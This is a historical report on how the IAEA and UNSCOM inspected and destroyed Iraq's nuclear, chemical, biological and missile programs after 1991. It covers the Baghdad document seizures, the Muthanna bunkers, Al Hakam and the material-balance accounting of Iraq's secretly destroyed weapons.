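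Chemical sampling contributed less to the early discoveries. Kelley found it powerful for confirming the composition of uranium that inspectors already had. He thinks environmental sampling, the search for tiny traces on surfaces, added little. The IAEA itself contaminated some of these samples and wrongly accused Iraq based on them. River sampling was more useful. By November 1992 inspectors had collected more than 550 samples of water and sediment from 52 sites along the Tigris and Euphrates, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993). Kelley says the results showed Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

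### The documents and the parking lot

Proof that Iraq had been trying to build a nuclear weapon came from its own files. Before dawn on 23 September 1991, an inspection team entered an office building in central Baghdad that American intelligence had identified. About 90 percent of the team was American, and many members could read Arabic. They found trunks full of technical reports, but Iraqi officials took the papers back by force. About six hours later, the Iraqis returned most of the papers after removing reports on weapons work.

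They did not get everything, because some inspectors had hidden papers in their clothes. One was a progress report on Al Atheer for the first half of 1990, which identified the site as where Iraq would develop and produce nuclear weapons.

The next day the team searched the program's headquarters nearby and refused to give up the documents it found. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days, while television crews broadcast the standoff around the world, then let them leave with a selection of the documents. These were less technical than those from the first building, but they helped show how Iraq had secretly bought its equipment. Dillon and Baute count about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports the program produced in the first building's collection.

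Iraq now said it had used Al Atheer only to study what a weapon would require, in case its leaders ever decided to build one. On 21 October it admitted that the site had been built partly for weapons work. Nearly four years later, in August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then hurriedly released more documents and admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a "crash programme" to extract the HEU from its reactor fuel for a first bomb.

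Two years earlier, Kelley had told reporters that "we don't think there is much left to find", according to Down To Earth's *N weapons destroyed* (1993). He was speaking from a technical point of view, and he was largely right about the hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from IAEA reports, records that inspectors had completed most of the destruction by November 1992 and found relatively few banned items afterwards. But some hardware was still missing. The UN Security Council's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997) reports that inspectors that year dug up equipment Iraq had buried and found many nearly new valves intended for centrifuges, along with a few undeclared EMIS parts. The inspectors' account of what Iraq had planned and learned had been much less complete than their account of its hardware.

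### Buildings and equipment

Bombing had already destroyed much of the program. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003), a review of the UN missions, counts 66 nuclear buildings destroyed by the war and 16 by inspectors. The inspectors used explosives mainly at Al Atheer. On 13 and 14 April 1992, they demolished its casting building and the control building for its explosion chamber, as *Photos of the Destruction of al-Atheer* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1992) shows. On the next mission, which began on 26 May, they destroyed three more buildings, totalling about 11,000 square metres of floor area. In July they destroyed eight buildings at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. The IAEA also had the electricity supply to these two sites reduced, which would have made it harder to reuse them for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS).

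Iraq provided the workers, materials and machinery for all this, and the IAEA reported that its cooperation with the demolition "cannot be faulted." But on the same mission in May, Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from taking photographs and placing seals, and would not name the suppliers of the centrifuge program. They complained that their earlier cooperation had not eased the sanctions. Iraq had already lost the buildings, so it gave up little by helping to demolish them, but the names of its suppliers might still be useful to it.

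Iraqi workers had started destroying equipment under the inspectors' supervision in October 1991. They cut up or crushed enrichment equipment and poured concrete into glove boxes, the sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. The EMIS magnets were especially hard to destroy. Iraq had tried to blow some up before the inspectors could find them, but the metal was too thick.

Cutting up the maraging steel would have left Iraq with the same valuable alloy in smaller pieces, so the IAEA planned to have it melted in a foundry near Basra and mixed with an equal amount of ordinary carbon steel. The mixing ruined the properties that made it suitable for centrifuges.

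The reports give different totals for the equipment. The FAS extracts from the IAEA's 1997 report to the Security Council give more than 1,900 items and 600 tons of special alloys. Dillon and Baute give more than 2,500 items, and Conetta gives more than 3,000 pieces of equipment and components. All three give similar figures for the alloys, so the equipment totals probably differ mainly because of what each source counts as one item.

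Inspectors left some equipment that Iraq could have used in a nuclear program. According to an IAEA summary reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the IAEA destroyed, removed or disabled all the single-use enrichment equipment it knew of, but let dual-use items such as machine tools stay in Iraq under monitoring.

### Getting the uranium out

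By September 1991 inspectors were gathering the uranium at Tuwaitha, where they could measure and guard it. Most of it was natural uranium, much of which stayed in Iraq under IAEA seal. The few grams of separated plutonium left the country that month.

The HEU reactor fuel was far more urgent because it was already enriched. The unused Soviet fuel, which contained 11.3 kilograms of uranium-235, left Iraq on two flights on 15 and 17 November 1991. The last unused fuel, which came from France and contained 473 grams of uranium-235, followed in June 1992. The two batches together contained less than half the IAEA's significant quantity.

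Fuel that had been in a reactor was harder to move. It was so radioactive that it needed heavy shielded containers, and during the bombing the Iraqis had taken some of it out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed inspectors where it was. The fuel then sat in water tanks that workers had to top up as the water evaporated.

From July 1991, the IAEA looked for a way to remove this fuel, and in November 1992 it asked several nuclear-armed states to find contractors. Only Russia's atomic energy ministry made an offer, with an American company as its main subcontractor. They signed a contract in June 1993, and the fuel left in two shipments between December 1993 and February 1994. Conetta puts the total at 208 spent fuel assemblies. The Russians were to reprocess them and store the recovered uranium until the IAEA sold it, or for up to three years. Iraq had no claim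 to the proceeds because the Security Council had ended its ownership of the fuel.

The removal therefore took almost three years from the ceasefire, and the fuel was Iraq's quickest route to a bomb for all of that time. Inspectors did not learn about the crash programme until 1995, when the fuel was already gone. Their regular checks gave some protection while the fuel was still in Iraq, because inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had taken it. But they blew up Al Atheer almost two years before the last HEU left Iraq, even though the site was years away from having any HEU of its own.

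### The cost of working fast

In early 1991, UNSCOM assumed that inspections might last only 90 days, so the Action Team rushed to destroy Iraq's carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors without studying them. Kelley writes that inspectors also blew up buildings without learning what experiments Iraq had done inside or how well the experiments had worked.

When inspectors later asked about equipment that the Action Team had destroyed, Iraqi officials often replied that the team ought to know what it had been destroying.

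The haste was understandable in 1991. Inspectors had just chased a convoy of hidden equipment, and anything they left intact might disappear again. Nobody could have known that inspections would continue until 1998. But the IAEA shipped some specialized equipment to its headquarters in Vienna, and it could have sent a few rotors of each design there too instead of destroying them all. The United States later did something similar in Libya, taking the country's centrifuges away whole.

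Losing the rotors made it harder to judge how long Iraq would need to rebuild. A country that has made one good rotor by luck is much further from an enrichment plant than one that has worked through several designs and knows why the early ones failed. The rotors could have helped inspectors tell which was true of Iraq. Without them, inspectors had to rely more on Iraqi documents and interviews, and Iraq had already misled them about the centrifuge program.

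### The drum in the garden

In 1991 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, buried some of the missing evidence in a drum in his Baghdad garden. The drum held centrifuge drawings and a few key components. He gave them to American officials in June 2003, after the invasion, and said he had been ordered to hide them so that Iraq could restart the program one day.

The drum would have saved Iraq a good deal of development work, because engineers could have copied the parts and followed the drawings without repeating the experiments behind them. The centrifuge group had moved to Rashdiya in 1987 and had one working machine by early 1991, so the drum might have saved as much as three or four years.

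It would not have given Iraq an enrichment plant. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and Dillon and Baute put the capacity of Iraq's one good machine at about 2 units a year. They also give a rule of thumb that a kilogram of weapons-usable uranium takes about 200 units. One machine would therefore need a century to produce a single kilogram. To make 20 kilograms in a year, the planned output of the two EMIS plants, Iraq would have needed:

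20 kilograms × 200 units per kilogram ÷ 2 units per machine = 2,000 machines

Iraq had never linked even a few centrifuges together. It would have had to replace the alloys that inspectors had ruined and find new foreign suppliers while under sanctions and monitoring. The drum could have shortened the design stage, but building and running 2,000 machines would probably have taken much longer.

### What the IAEA could say in 1998

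By 1998 the IAEA believed it had a "technically coherent picture" of the program, meaning that the documents, sites, equipment and interviews were broadly consistent with one another. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 1998) reports no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or could still produce useful amounts of weapon-usable material.

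According to the same report, the agency could not rule out that Iraq still had centrifuge components or copies of weapon documents, or that it was doing computer studies of weapons or running a small chain of centrifuges without inspectors noticing. Iraq also still had the program's experienced staff. An IAEA report from that July went further and called it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components. Obeidi's drum contained documents and components of this kind, and inspectors did not know about it.

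Some of the doubts concerned Iraq's intentions. Annan (1997), in *Letter Dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*, passed on a briefing in which the IAEA asked when, "if ever", Iraq had abandoned the program. Iraq said it had done so in April 1991, but it kept hiding banned items until at least August 1995. It blamed Hussein Kamel, who was dead by then, and said it could not explain his motives. In May 1997, Iraq also told inspectors about a high-level committee for limiting the damage from its treaty violations, but later claimed the committee had never existed.

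The IAEA told the Security Council that some uncertainty was inevitable and that deciding how much to accept was a political judgement. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) states that by December 1998 the agency had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues, only questions about the past program. The distinction is reasonable, since better answers about old centrifuge designs would have helped inspectors estimate how quickly Iraq could start again but would not have given them anything more to destroy.

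The IAEA was more worried that Iraq might buy highly enriched uranium or plutonium abroad, and it admitted that its monitoring in Iraq might not detect such a purchase. It would have to rely largely on other countries to guard their own material.

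## How UNSCOM destroyed Iraq's chemical, biological and missile plants

UNSCOM, the UN commission for Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons, had far more material to dispose of than the IAEA did. Its decisions about equipment were also harder, because a centrifuge rotor has few uses besides enriching uranium, while a steel reactor vessel can make pesticide as well as nerve agent, and a fermenter can be used to make vaccine as well as to grow anthrax. UNSCOM had to decide whether to destroy each such item or to tag it, let Iraq keep it, and check later how Iraq used it.

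### Destroying the stockpile at Muthanna

Iraq disguised Muthanna, a complex of about 100 square kilometres northwest of Baghdad, as a pesticide company. It alone supplied Iraq's armed forces with chemical munitions, according to *Past storage, handling and deployment of chemical and biological munitions by Iraq* (2004) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Coalition aircraft bombed the complex heavily in early 1991. The bombing ended production, but large stocks of agent and munitions survived, according to *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex*, an annex to the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for weapons programs after the 2003 invasion.

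In October 1991, a team of more than 50 people began a month-long survey of what was left. According to UNMOVIC, the mustard agent was still about 90 percent pure, but most of the nerve agent had decayed to less than 10 percent purity. Many of the munitions were corroded or leaking, and the Iraqis did not always know what was in them. One early shipment to Muthanna included 14 missile warheads that supposedly held only alcohol. Workers had opened ten of them when the senior Iraqi official present said the other four contained sarin, a nerve agent.

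UNSCOM had Iraq bring all its munitions to Muthanna for destruction, except those too dangerous to move. UNSCOM's Chemical Destruction Group, which drew on over 100 experts, supervised the work from June 1992 to June 1994. Iraqi workers converted a former sarin plant that bombing had left largely intact into one that broke down nerve agent with caustic soda. Iraq built an incinerator for the mustard agent from equipment it had bought for its weapons program. When the nerve agent was gone, workers destroyed the converted plant so that nobody could convert it back.

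Getting the agent out of the munitions was the hardest step. The mustard-filled artillery shells had thick walls and no filler plugs, and workers using drills opened fewer than one a day. At that rate, opening all 12,792 shells would have taken 35 years. The Group switched to small explosive charges, and on the best day workers opened 1,000 shells.

*Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*, a 1994 summary of UNSCOM's results, gives the totals for the two years:

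- over 28,000 chemical munitions
- more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents
- nearly 1.8 million litres of liquid precursors, plus more than 1,000 tonnes of solid ones and 648 barrels

UNMOVIC's later accounts give a higher figure of 40,048 munitions, 18,223 of them empty. The figure is probably higher because it includes munitions destroyed before the Group arrived. According to *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations*, the Iraqi government's account, workers had already destroyed 12,500 empty munitions by then. Adding those to the 28,000 gives roughly UNMOVIC's figure.

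UNSCOM was less thorough in recording these totals than in destroying the weapons. The Security Council's resolutions required it to destroy them, but not to keep a full inventory as it went. Iraq sometimes asked for a destruction certificate only long afterwards, and these late certificates could be less precise. UNMOVIC notes that exact records became important only once it was clear that Iraq's declarations were wrong.

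### The sealed bunkers

The Group sealed leaking munitions in bunkers only if it could not safely reach them. At Khamissiyah, a bombed depot in southern Iraq, workers destroyed 463 rockets on the spot in early 1992 because moving them was too dangerous. At Muthanna they blew rockets open 20 at a time over fuel, and the fireball destroyed the nerve agent. A helicopter crew first checked that the area was clear for six kilometres downwind.

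Bunker 13 at Muthanna was an exception. A bomb hit its roof on 8 February 1991. Iraq said the bunker held 2,500 sarin-filled rockets at the time, but the inspectors could not count them because the roof had collapsed and there was an unexploded bomb inside. The US Department of Defense's *UNSCOM Information on Bunker 2* describes photographs of a bombed rocket bunker at Muthanna, probably the same one under a different number. They show that an intense fire had burned inside and that debris from the roof had buried many of the rockets.

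The Group left the rockets where they were. Iraqi workers also stored about 200 tonnes of toxic cyanide and arsenic compounds in the bunker, then filled the space under the hole with soil and capped it with concrete. They closed the entrances with brick and reinforced concrete more than 1.5 metres thick. Bunker 41, nearby, held items that the workers could not clean completely, including about 2,000 drained mustard shells found late in the operation, 605 large containers with hardened residue, and parts of the dismantled incinerator.

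UNSCOM regarded sealing the bunkers as "rendering harmless", the third method that Resolution 687 allowed. The contents were harmless only as long as the bunkers stayed shut. In a protocol signed on 13 June 1994, Iraq promised to inspect the seals every month and to ask UNSCOM's permission before opening them. UNSCOM's inspectors also checked the seals every 24 days, when they came to service two air samplers. Iraq kept guarding the site after the inspectors left the country in 1998, and every seal was intact when UN inspectors returned in November 2002.

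The arrangement broke down after the invasion of March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found that people had broken into all the sealed structures it inspected and removed some equipment. Its field detectors indicated chemical agent in the bunkers, although such detectors can also react to its harmless remains. By 2005 people were farming land 500 metres away. UNMOVIC, which could watch the site only by satellite, did not know whether anyone had repaired the seals.

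On 11 June 2014 armed groups entered Muthanna. The next morning, a project manager watched them loot equipment on a security camera until they disabled the system. The Trench's *Threat posed by Islamic State’s capture of Iraq’s Muthanna CW site* argues that the jihadist group Islamic State could do almost nothing with the bunkers' contents because the seals were thick and the chemical agents had decayed. The first reason is doubtful, since it assumes that somebody had repaired the seals after 2003.

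The decay of the agents is better evidence. Most of the sarin that inspectors sampled in 1991 was already nearly useless, and the rockets had spent another 23 years in Bunker 13. Mustard lasts much longer. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) records that a dozen shells recovered elsewhere in Iraq in 1997 and 1998 still held mustard that was 94 to 97 percent pure. But workers had drained and burned out the shells in Bunker 41 before storing them. The contents of the bunkers therefore probably posed a greater danger to looters than to anyone they might have attacked. Nobody could be certain, because no inspector had sampled the rockets in Bunker 13. UNMOVIC's worst-case estimate was 15,000 litres of nerve agent.

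### Which chemical equipment Iraq could keep

UNSCOM generally decided what to destroy based on an item's history. If Iraq had bought or used equipment for chemical weapons, UNSCOM wanted it destroyed. If inspectors could not clearly link it to the program, Iraq could keep it with a permanent tag. For example, inspectors found almost 100 metalworking machines at a sugar factory in Mosul in late 1991. The machines could have done ordinary repair work, but they came from Muthanna's workshops and had made bomb casings. UNSCOM told Iraq to send them back to Muthanna, where workers destroyed most of the bomb-making equipment the next summer.

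A rule based on equipment's history spares legitimate factories, but it works only if inspectors know that history, and much of what UNSCOM knew came from Iraq. A rule based on what equipment *could* do would have been simpler, and Iraq could not have avoided it by lying about the past. But it would have shut down legitimate factories, because much of a country's chemical industry could in principle make weapons.

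UNSCOM also applied the rule unevenly. In April 1993 it decided that Iraq had to dismantle a whole precursor plant at Fallujah because Iraq had bought some of the plant's equipment specifically for chemical weapons. Yet in February 1994 inspectors tagged about 240 pieces of dual-use equipment that Iraq had also acquired through the weapons program, and let Iraq keep them for the time being.

Verification was also weak in the rubble at Muthanna, where inspectors did not always check whether machines under collapsed roofs still worked. According to the Iraq Survey Group, UNSCOM counted a facility as destroyed if Iraq had permanently disabled its equipment and inspectors had documented this, if Iraq had moved the tagged equipment to civilian work, or if bombing had left the facility unusable.

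In 1997 UNSCOM reversed some of its earlier decisions to let Iraq keep equipment. Iraq had released many more documents after Hussein Kamel's defection, and under pressure it admitted that it had used 48 of these pieces in its work on VX, another nerve agent. That autumn UNSCOM had Iraqi workers destroy them and many other items. Cutting up the big reactor vessels was slow, so the inspectors had them partly cut and then filled with concrete. Iraq later repaired some of the equipment.

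Iraq protested that UNSCOM was destroying dual-use equipment it had already approved for civilian use. Iraq's account gives the loss as 375 pieces of production equipment in one passage and 385 in another, along with 90 analytical instruments and 275 tons of chemicals. Iraq also accused UNSCOM of inventing new issues to keep the sanctions in place.

Iraq had a point about the reversal, since a factory manager who had built a production line around a tagged vessel could reasonably have expected to keep it. But UNSCOM had approved the equipment without knowing its full history, which Iraq had concealed. If false information could secure a permanent exemption, states would have an incentive to lie early.

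Iraq and UNSCOM also disagreed about 197 pieces of glass production equipment. Iraq said they were general-purpose glassware it had moved to a light-bulb factory for a planned workshop. UNSCOM found that Iraq had removed them from its main chemical weapons site before inspectors arrived in 1991, then repeatedly moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, which a planned workshop hardly explains.

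UNSCOM sometimes released chemicals for civilian use instead of destroying them. It released about 200 tonnes of an industrial acid, of which Iraq used 60 tonnes, and inspectors monitored the rest. It also released two other chemicals to a paint company, but had them destroyed a few years later.

### How inspectors misjudged Al Hakam

Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, stood in the desert 60 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq built it in secret in 1988, ordering equipment in the names of other organizations. According to UNMOVIC (2005), this secrecy was why the coalition did not identify the site before the 1991 war and never bombed it. Iraq tried to buy large fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow, but foreign suppliers could not get export licences, so it took a set from a veterinary laboratory.

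By the time inspectors first saw Al Hakam in 1991, Iraq had removed the obvious signs of weapons work. Officials said the plant made animal feed from yeast, and it later produced a bacterial insecticide. It expanded over the four years after that first visit. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group (2004) that the insecticide work was a cover for keeping the equipment and the ability to use it.

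In April 1994, a team of 21 inspectors visited 30 biological sites. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) summarizes a former UNSCOM official's account of the team's internal report. The team concluded that Iraq could not use Al Hakam to make biological weapons because the plant lacked proper barriers to keep dangerous microbes away from workers and the surroundings. It also concluded that UNSCOM now knew everything important about Iraq's biological activities. This infuriated some members of the team and UNSCOM's own biological weapons analysts.

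The team confused safety with capability. Containment protects staff but isn't needed to grow bacteria, so a government willing to risk its workers' lives can do without it. The team still recommended further monitoring, so the plant remained subject to inspection despite the mistake. In June another team tagged 330 pieces of equipment at 31 biological sites.

Most of the evidence that exposed Al Hakam came from outside Iraq. Foreign companies told UNSCOM what equipment they had sold Iraq and how much growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had bought far more medium than it needed for the laboratory research it had admitted to. In July 1995, about 15 months after the inspectors had judged Al Hakam unsuitable, Iraq admitted it had built the plant for biological weapons.

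### Why UNSCOM demolished all of it

The demolition took more than a month and ended on 20 June 1996. Iraqi workers, supervised by a team of 20 from seven countries, blew up every building and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems (United Nations, 1996). They damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete. UNSCOM let Iraq keep some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other dual-use items, and planned to tag the most important of them.

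UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) shows how differently UNSCOM treated other biological sites.

| Site | Original purpose | What workers destroyed | What Iraq kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam | Biological weapons | All buildings and utilities, and over 300 pieces of equipment | Roads and some general-purpose items |
| Foot-and-mouth vaccine plant | Animal vaccines | About 40 pieces of equipment | Buildings and other equipment, with the air-handling system disabled |
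| Al-Fudhaliyah research centre | Agricultural research | Six pieces of equipment | Buildings and other equipment |
| Al Kindi veterinary company | Animal vaccines | Equipment it had passed to Al Hakam | The rest of the company |

Iraq had built the plant to make vaccines but had used it to produce botulinum toxin, though only temporarily, by its own account. UNSCOM therefore destroyed only the equipment that had made the toxin, tagged the rest and kept monitoring the plant. Inspectors took samples to identify that equipment, but relied largely on Iraq's declarations and the memories of staff.

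Al Hakam had no such civilian history, since Iraq had built the whole site for weapons, and Resolution 687 required Iraq's weapons factories to be eliminated along with the weapons. Letting the plant make animal feed and insecticide would also have repeated the 1991 to 1995 arrangement, which had preserved the equipment and given the staff a reason to stay. Iraq lost little when the plant closed, since UNMOVIC was not sure that the yeast production had succeeded.

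Blowing up the buildings probably added little to the time Iraq would have needed to rebuild, because sheds and pipes are quicker to replace than fermenters, which Iraq had been unable to buy abroad in 1988. But the demolition made rebuilding easier to detect, because any new building on the cleared site would have been obvious. UNSCOM left the roads intact so that inspectors could keep visiting.

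Iraq still had fermenters elsewhere. The vaccine plant kept some stainless steel ones, along with centrifuges, freeze driers and a dozen mobile tanks, all tagged. Iraq had originally equipped Al Hakam by taking machinery from a civilian laboratory. Without the inspectors' regular visits, it could have done the same again, perhaps within months.

Iraq resisted the destruction of Al Hakam mainly by insisting for four years that the plant was civilian. After admitting that it was not, Iraq supplied the workers for the demolition, and UNSCOM publicly complimented both sides on their cooperation. As with the IAEA's demolitions at Al Atheer, Iraq was cooperating in the destruction of a site that inspectors already understood.

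### Missiles and the 150-kilometre limit

Resolution 687 banned Iraqi missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, their major parts, and the plants that repaired or produced them. The ban covered missiles like the Al Hussein, a modified Soviet Scud with a range of 650 kilometres, which Iraq had fired at Israel in 1991. Iraq could still design, build and test shorter-range missiles.

Bombing had already destroyed all the buildings and equipment that Project 144, the organization that modified Scuds, had used to produce missile warheads. In 1992 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to bring ingredients for solid rocket fuel to Muthanna, where workers disposed of them alongside the chemical weapons. One ingredient, ammonium perchlorate, also works as a fertilizer. Workers sprayed it over the ground, soaked it with water and harrowed it into the soil.

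UNSCOM spared general-purpose factories that had contributed to several programs. The Nasser State Establishment had made casings for chemical and biological bombs, but UNSCOM left its ordinary machinery in place under monitoring. It did the same with the heavy engineering works that had built storage tanks for Al Hakam. Destroying every machine that could make a weapon part would have eliminated most of Iraq's metalworking industry.

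Legal missile equipment was especially hard to separate from illegal equipment, because the same lathe or fuel mixer can often be used for both a 140-kilometre missile and a 300-kilometre one. Some items were easier to classify, such as certain liquid propellants that UNSCOM considered usable only in banned missiles. For most other equipment, inspectors had to establish what Iraq had used it for and then monitor what Iraq made with it.

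Inspectors also had to check the missiles themselves. A missile's range depends partly on its payload, so one that flies 150 kilometres with a heavy warhead may fly further with a light one. According to UNMOVIC (2005), the long-term monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in Resolution 715 of 1991 extended the restrictions to other kinds of delivery system.

Iraq designed missiles to reach the full range it was allowed. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq’s Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) lists two versions of the Ababil-100 missile, one with liquid fuel and one with solid fuel, each with a planned range of 150 kilometres. The liquid-fuel version became the Al Samoud, and the solid-fuel version became the Al Fatah. Engineers later widened the Al Samoud from 500 to 760 millimetres, which made room for more fuel, but its official range remained 150 kilometres.

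This legal work kept engineers in practice and gave Iraq a reason to maintain factories, suppliers and test sites. To build longer-range missiles again, Iraq would mainly have had to enlarge or adapt what it already had. It could therefore probably have rebuilt its missile program much faster than its nuclear weapons program, which would have needed a new enrichment plant.

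## Iraq's secret destruction of 1991 and the accounts that could not be closed

In April 1991 Iraq decided to show inspectors only part of its arsenal. Butler (1998), who headed UNSCOM at the time, told the Security Council in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation* that Iraq had held back two-thirds of its working long-range missiles, more than half of its chemical munitions and all its biological weapons. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed most of this hidden stock in the summer of 1991. Resolution 687 banned these weapons and required inspectors to supervise their destruction, so by destroying them in secret Iraq broke the resolution and lost its best chance of proving that they were gone.

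### Why Iraq acted in secret

*Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, traces the policy to Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programs. Iraqi scientists advised him to declare everything, because they doubted that anyone could hide programs with thousands of employees. Kamel chose to disclose only what he thought outsiders already knew. Outsiders knew a lot about Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons, which it had used against Iran in the 1980s, but much less about its nuclear and biological work.

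Iraqi officials expected the inspections to last months and hoped to keep up the pretence that long. In late June, inspectors photographed the convoy of nuclear equipment near Falluja, and within weeks Iraqis were blowing up hidden missiles and warheads in the desert. The timing suggests that the weapons had become a liability. Iraq would be in more trouble if inspectors found them, and declaring them would mean admitting that its April declaration was false. Destroying them secretly seemed to avoid both problems.

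Iraq also wanted to hide how far its programs had advanced. It later told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed missile components to conceal which ones it had managed to buy or make.

By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had destroyed all the missiles Iraq had declared and concluded that there must be more. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had had more, and said it had destroyed them the previous summer. This was only partly true. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), Iraq had kept its most important parts and tools for making missile engines, which it secretly destroyed between March and May 1992. It still denied ever having had biological weapons.

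In a November 1997 letter, Iraq told the Security Council that the 1991 destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it. Yet two years earlier, Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles. South Africa, by contrast, had kept the manufacturing records of its bombs.

### What Hussein Kamel said

After Kamel's defection in August 1995, the Iraqi government blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a farm where, it said, he had hidden documents. The inspectors collected more than a million pages, but only about 200 documents concerned biological weapons. UNSCOM realized that Iraq had badly misled it for four years. It withdrew some of its earlier favourable findings, which it had reached largely by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

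On 22 August, Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, and two colleagues interviewed Kamel in Amman for about three hours. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel said he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons. He added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." But he also said that Iraq still had blueprints, moulds for missile parts and computer disks, and that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers. He called keeping the launchers a first step towards returning to production.

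Kamel had just broken with Saddam Hussein and said he would work against the government. He could have damaged it by telling UNSCOM that Iraq still had weapons, so his statement that they were gone deserved some weight. But he was a poor witness on details. He said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then seemed to say it had done so before the inspectors arrived. He also denied that there had been a crash programme to use reactor fuel for a bomb, although Iraq had admitted to one.

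UNSCOM could not reasonably close its files based only on the word of the man who had designed the concealment. In June 1996, UNSCOM and Iraq agreed to concentrate on accounting for the weapons, including those that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own.

### Digging for the remains

From August 1997 to June 1998, inspectors excavated the desert sites where Iraq said it had destroyed and buried its missile warheads. They were mainly looking for "special" warheads, which were made to carry chemical or biological agents.

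Iraq had tampered with the evidence. It admitted that in 1992 it had planted pieces of ordinary warheads at places where it claimed to have destroyed special ones. When inspectors found pieces of special warheads at a site Iraq had not listed, officials said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 they conceded that the unlisted site was also a destruction site.

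Aerial photographs contradicted some of the dates Iraq gave. Iraq said that 15 special warheads had reached a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them the next day. It produced a document to support this. A photograph of the site from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of demolition.

Other evidence was no longer in its original form. Iraq said it had blown up and buried about 100 tonnes of engine parts near Tikrit, but inspectors could account for only 12 tonnes. Iraq then said it had dug up some of the parts in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the ingots from this and other meltings, and could verify 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq next said it had thrown some of the material into rivers and canals.

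Iraq had declared that it filled five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. When laboratory scientists found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven, an Iraqi official suggested that the numbers might be the other way round. He had no documents to support this, and by Iraq's own account he had worked it out partly from the laboratory results. Butler acknowledged that some of Iraq's stories proved correct, but inspectors could not treat an Iraqi account as independent evidence if Iraq had adjusted it to fit their findings.

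### The material balance

UNSCOM organized all this evidence with a simple sum, which it called a material balance:

remaining = imported + produced − used − destroyed

If inspectors can verify every number on the right, they know how many weapons the state still has. The uranium-235 balance in South Africa worked on the same principle.

The balance for missile warheads, as Iraq declared it in 1998, looked like this:

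| | Imported | Made in Iraq | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 819 | 121 | 940 |
| Fired, tested or otherwise used | 662 | 18 | 680 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Remaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The account's reliability depends on how many of its numbers inspectors could confirm. The numbers add up perfectly, but this means little because Iraq supplied them and had changed them several times.

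The excavations went well for the special warheads. Iraq said it had destroyed 45 of them alone, and inspectors found remains of between 43 and 45. But they could not find any trace of about 50 of the ordinary warheads, although they had searched every site that Iraq named. If they counted only the destruction that they could confirm, the 210 shrank to about 160:

940 − 680 − 50 − 160 = 50

The number of warheads left in Iraq was therefore somewhere between zero and 50. No inspector had seen any of these 50 warheads after the war and no document mentioned them, so the missing scrap was the only reason to think they might exist. Iraq might have kept them, but it might also have counted some warheads twice or destroyed them too thoroughly to leave recognizable pieces. Fifty was not a firm upper limit either, because Iraq never produced the records that would have confirmed how many warheads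 it had made.

Other balances could narrow the range. A warhead is of little use without a missile, and the evidence on missiles was much better because the foreign supplier had given UNSCOM delivery data and serial numbers. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 imported missiles. It could not account for seven more that Iraq had built itself and described as training missiles. Unless Iraq had secretly built others, it had at most nine missiles for those 50 warheads.

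The propellant balance looks far more alarming when taken alone. Iraq had imported 818 tonnes of the main fuel, about a tonne per missile, and claimed without any documents to have destroyed 137 tonnes of it, enough for well over a hundred missiles. UNSCOM argued that if Iraq had kept any of this fuel, it had probably kept missiles too, since the fuel had no other use. Reasoning from the missiles to the fuel is more sensible, because the missile count rested on the supplier's records and on engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own.

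Any other number in the sum could cause the same problem. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document which indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might still have those bombs. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it.

Iraq declared that it had imported 1,500 kilograms of peptone, a nutrient for growing bacteria. It said that it had used 45 kilograms, lost 705 and had 750 left, and that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone from a school during the war. UNSCOM had reason to think the theft story was untrue, and suspected that Iraq had chosen the 705-kilogram figure to make the account balance.

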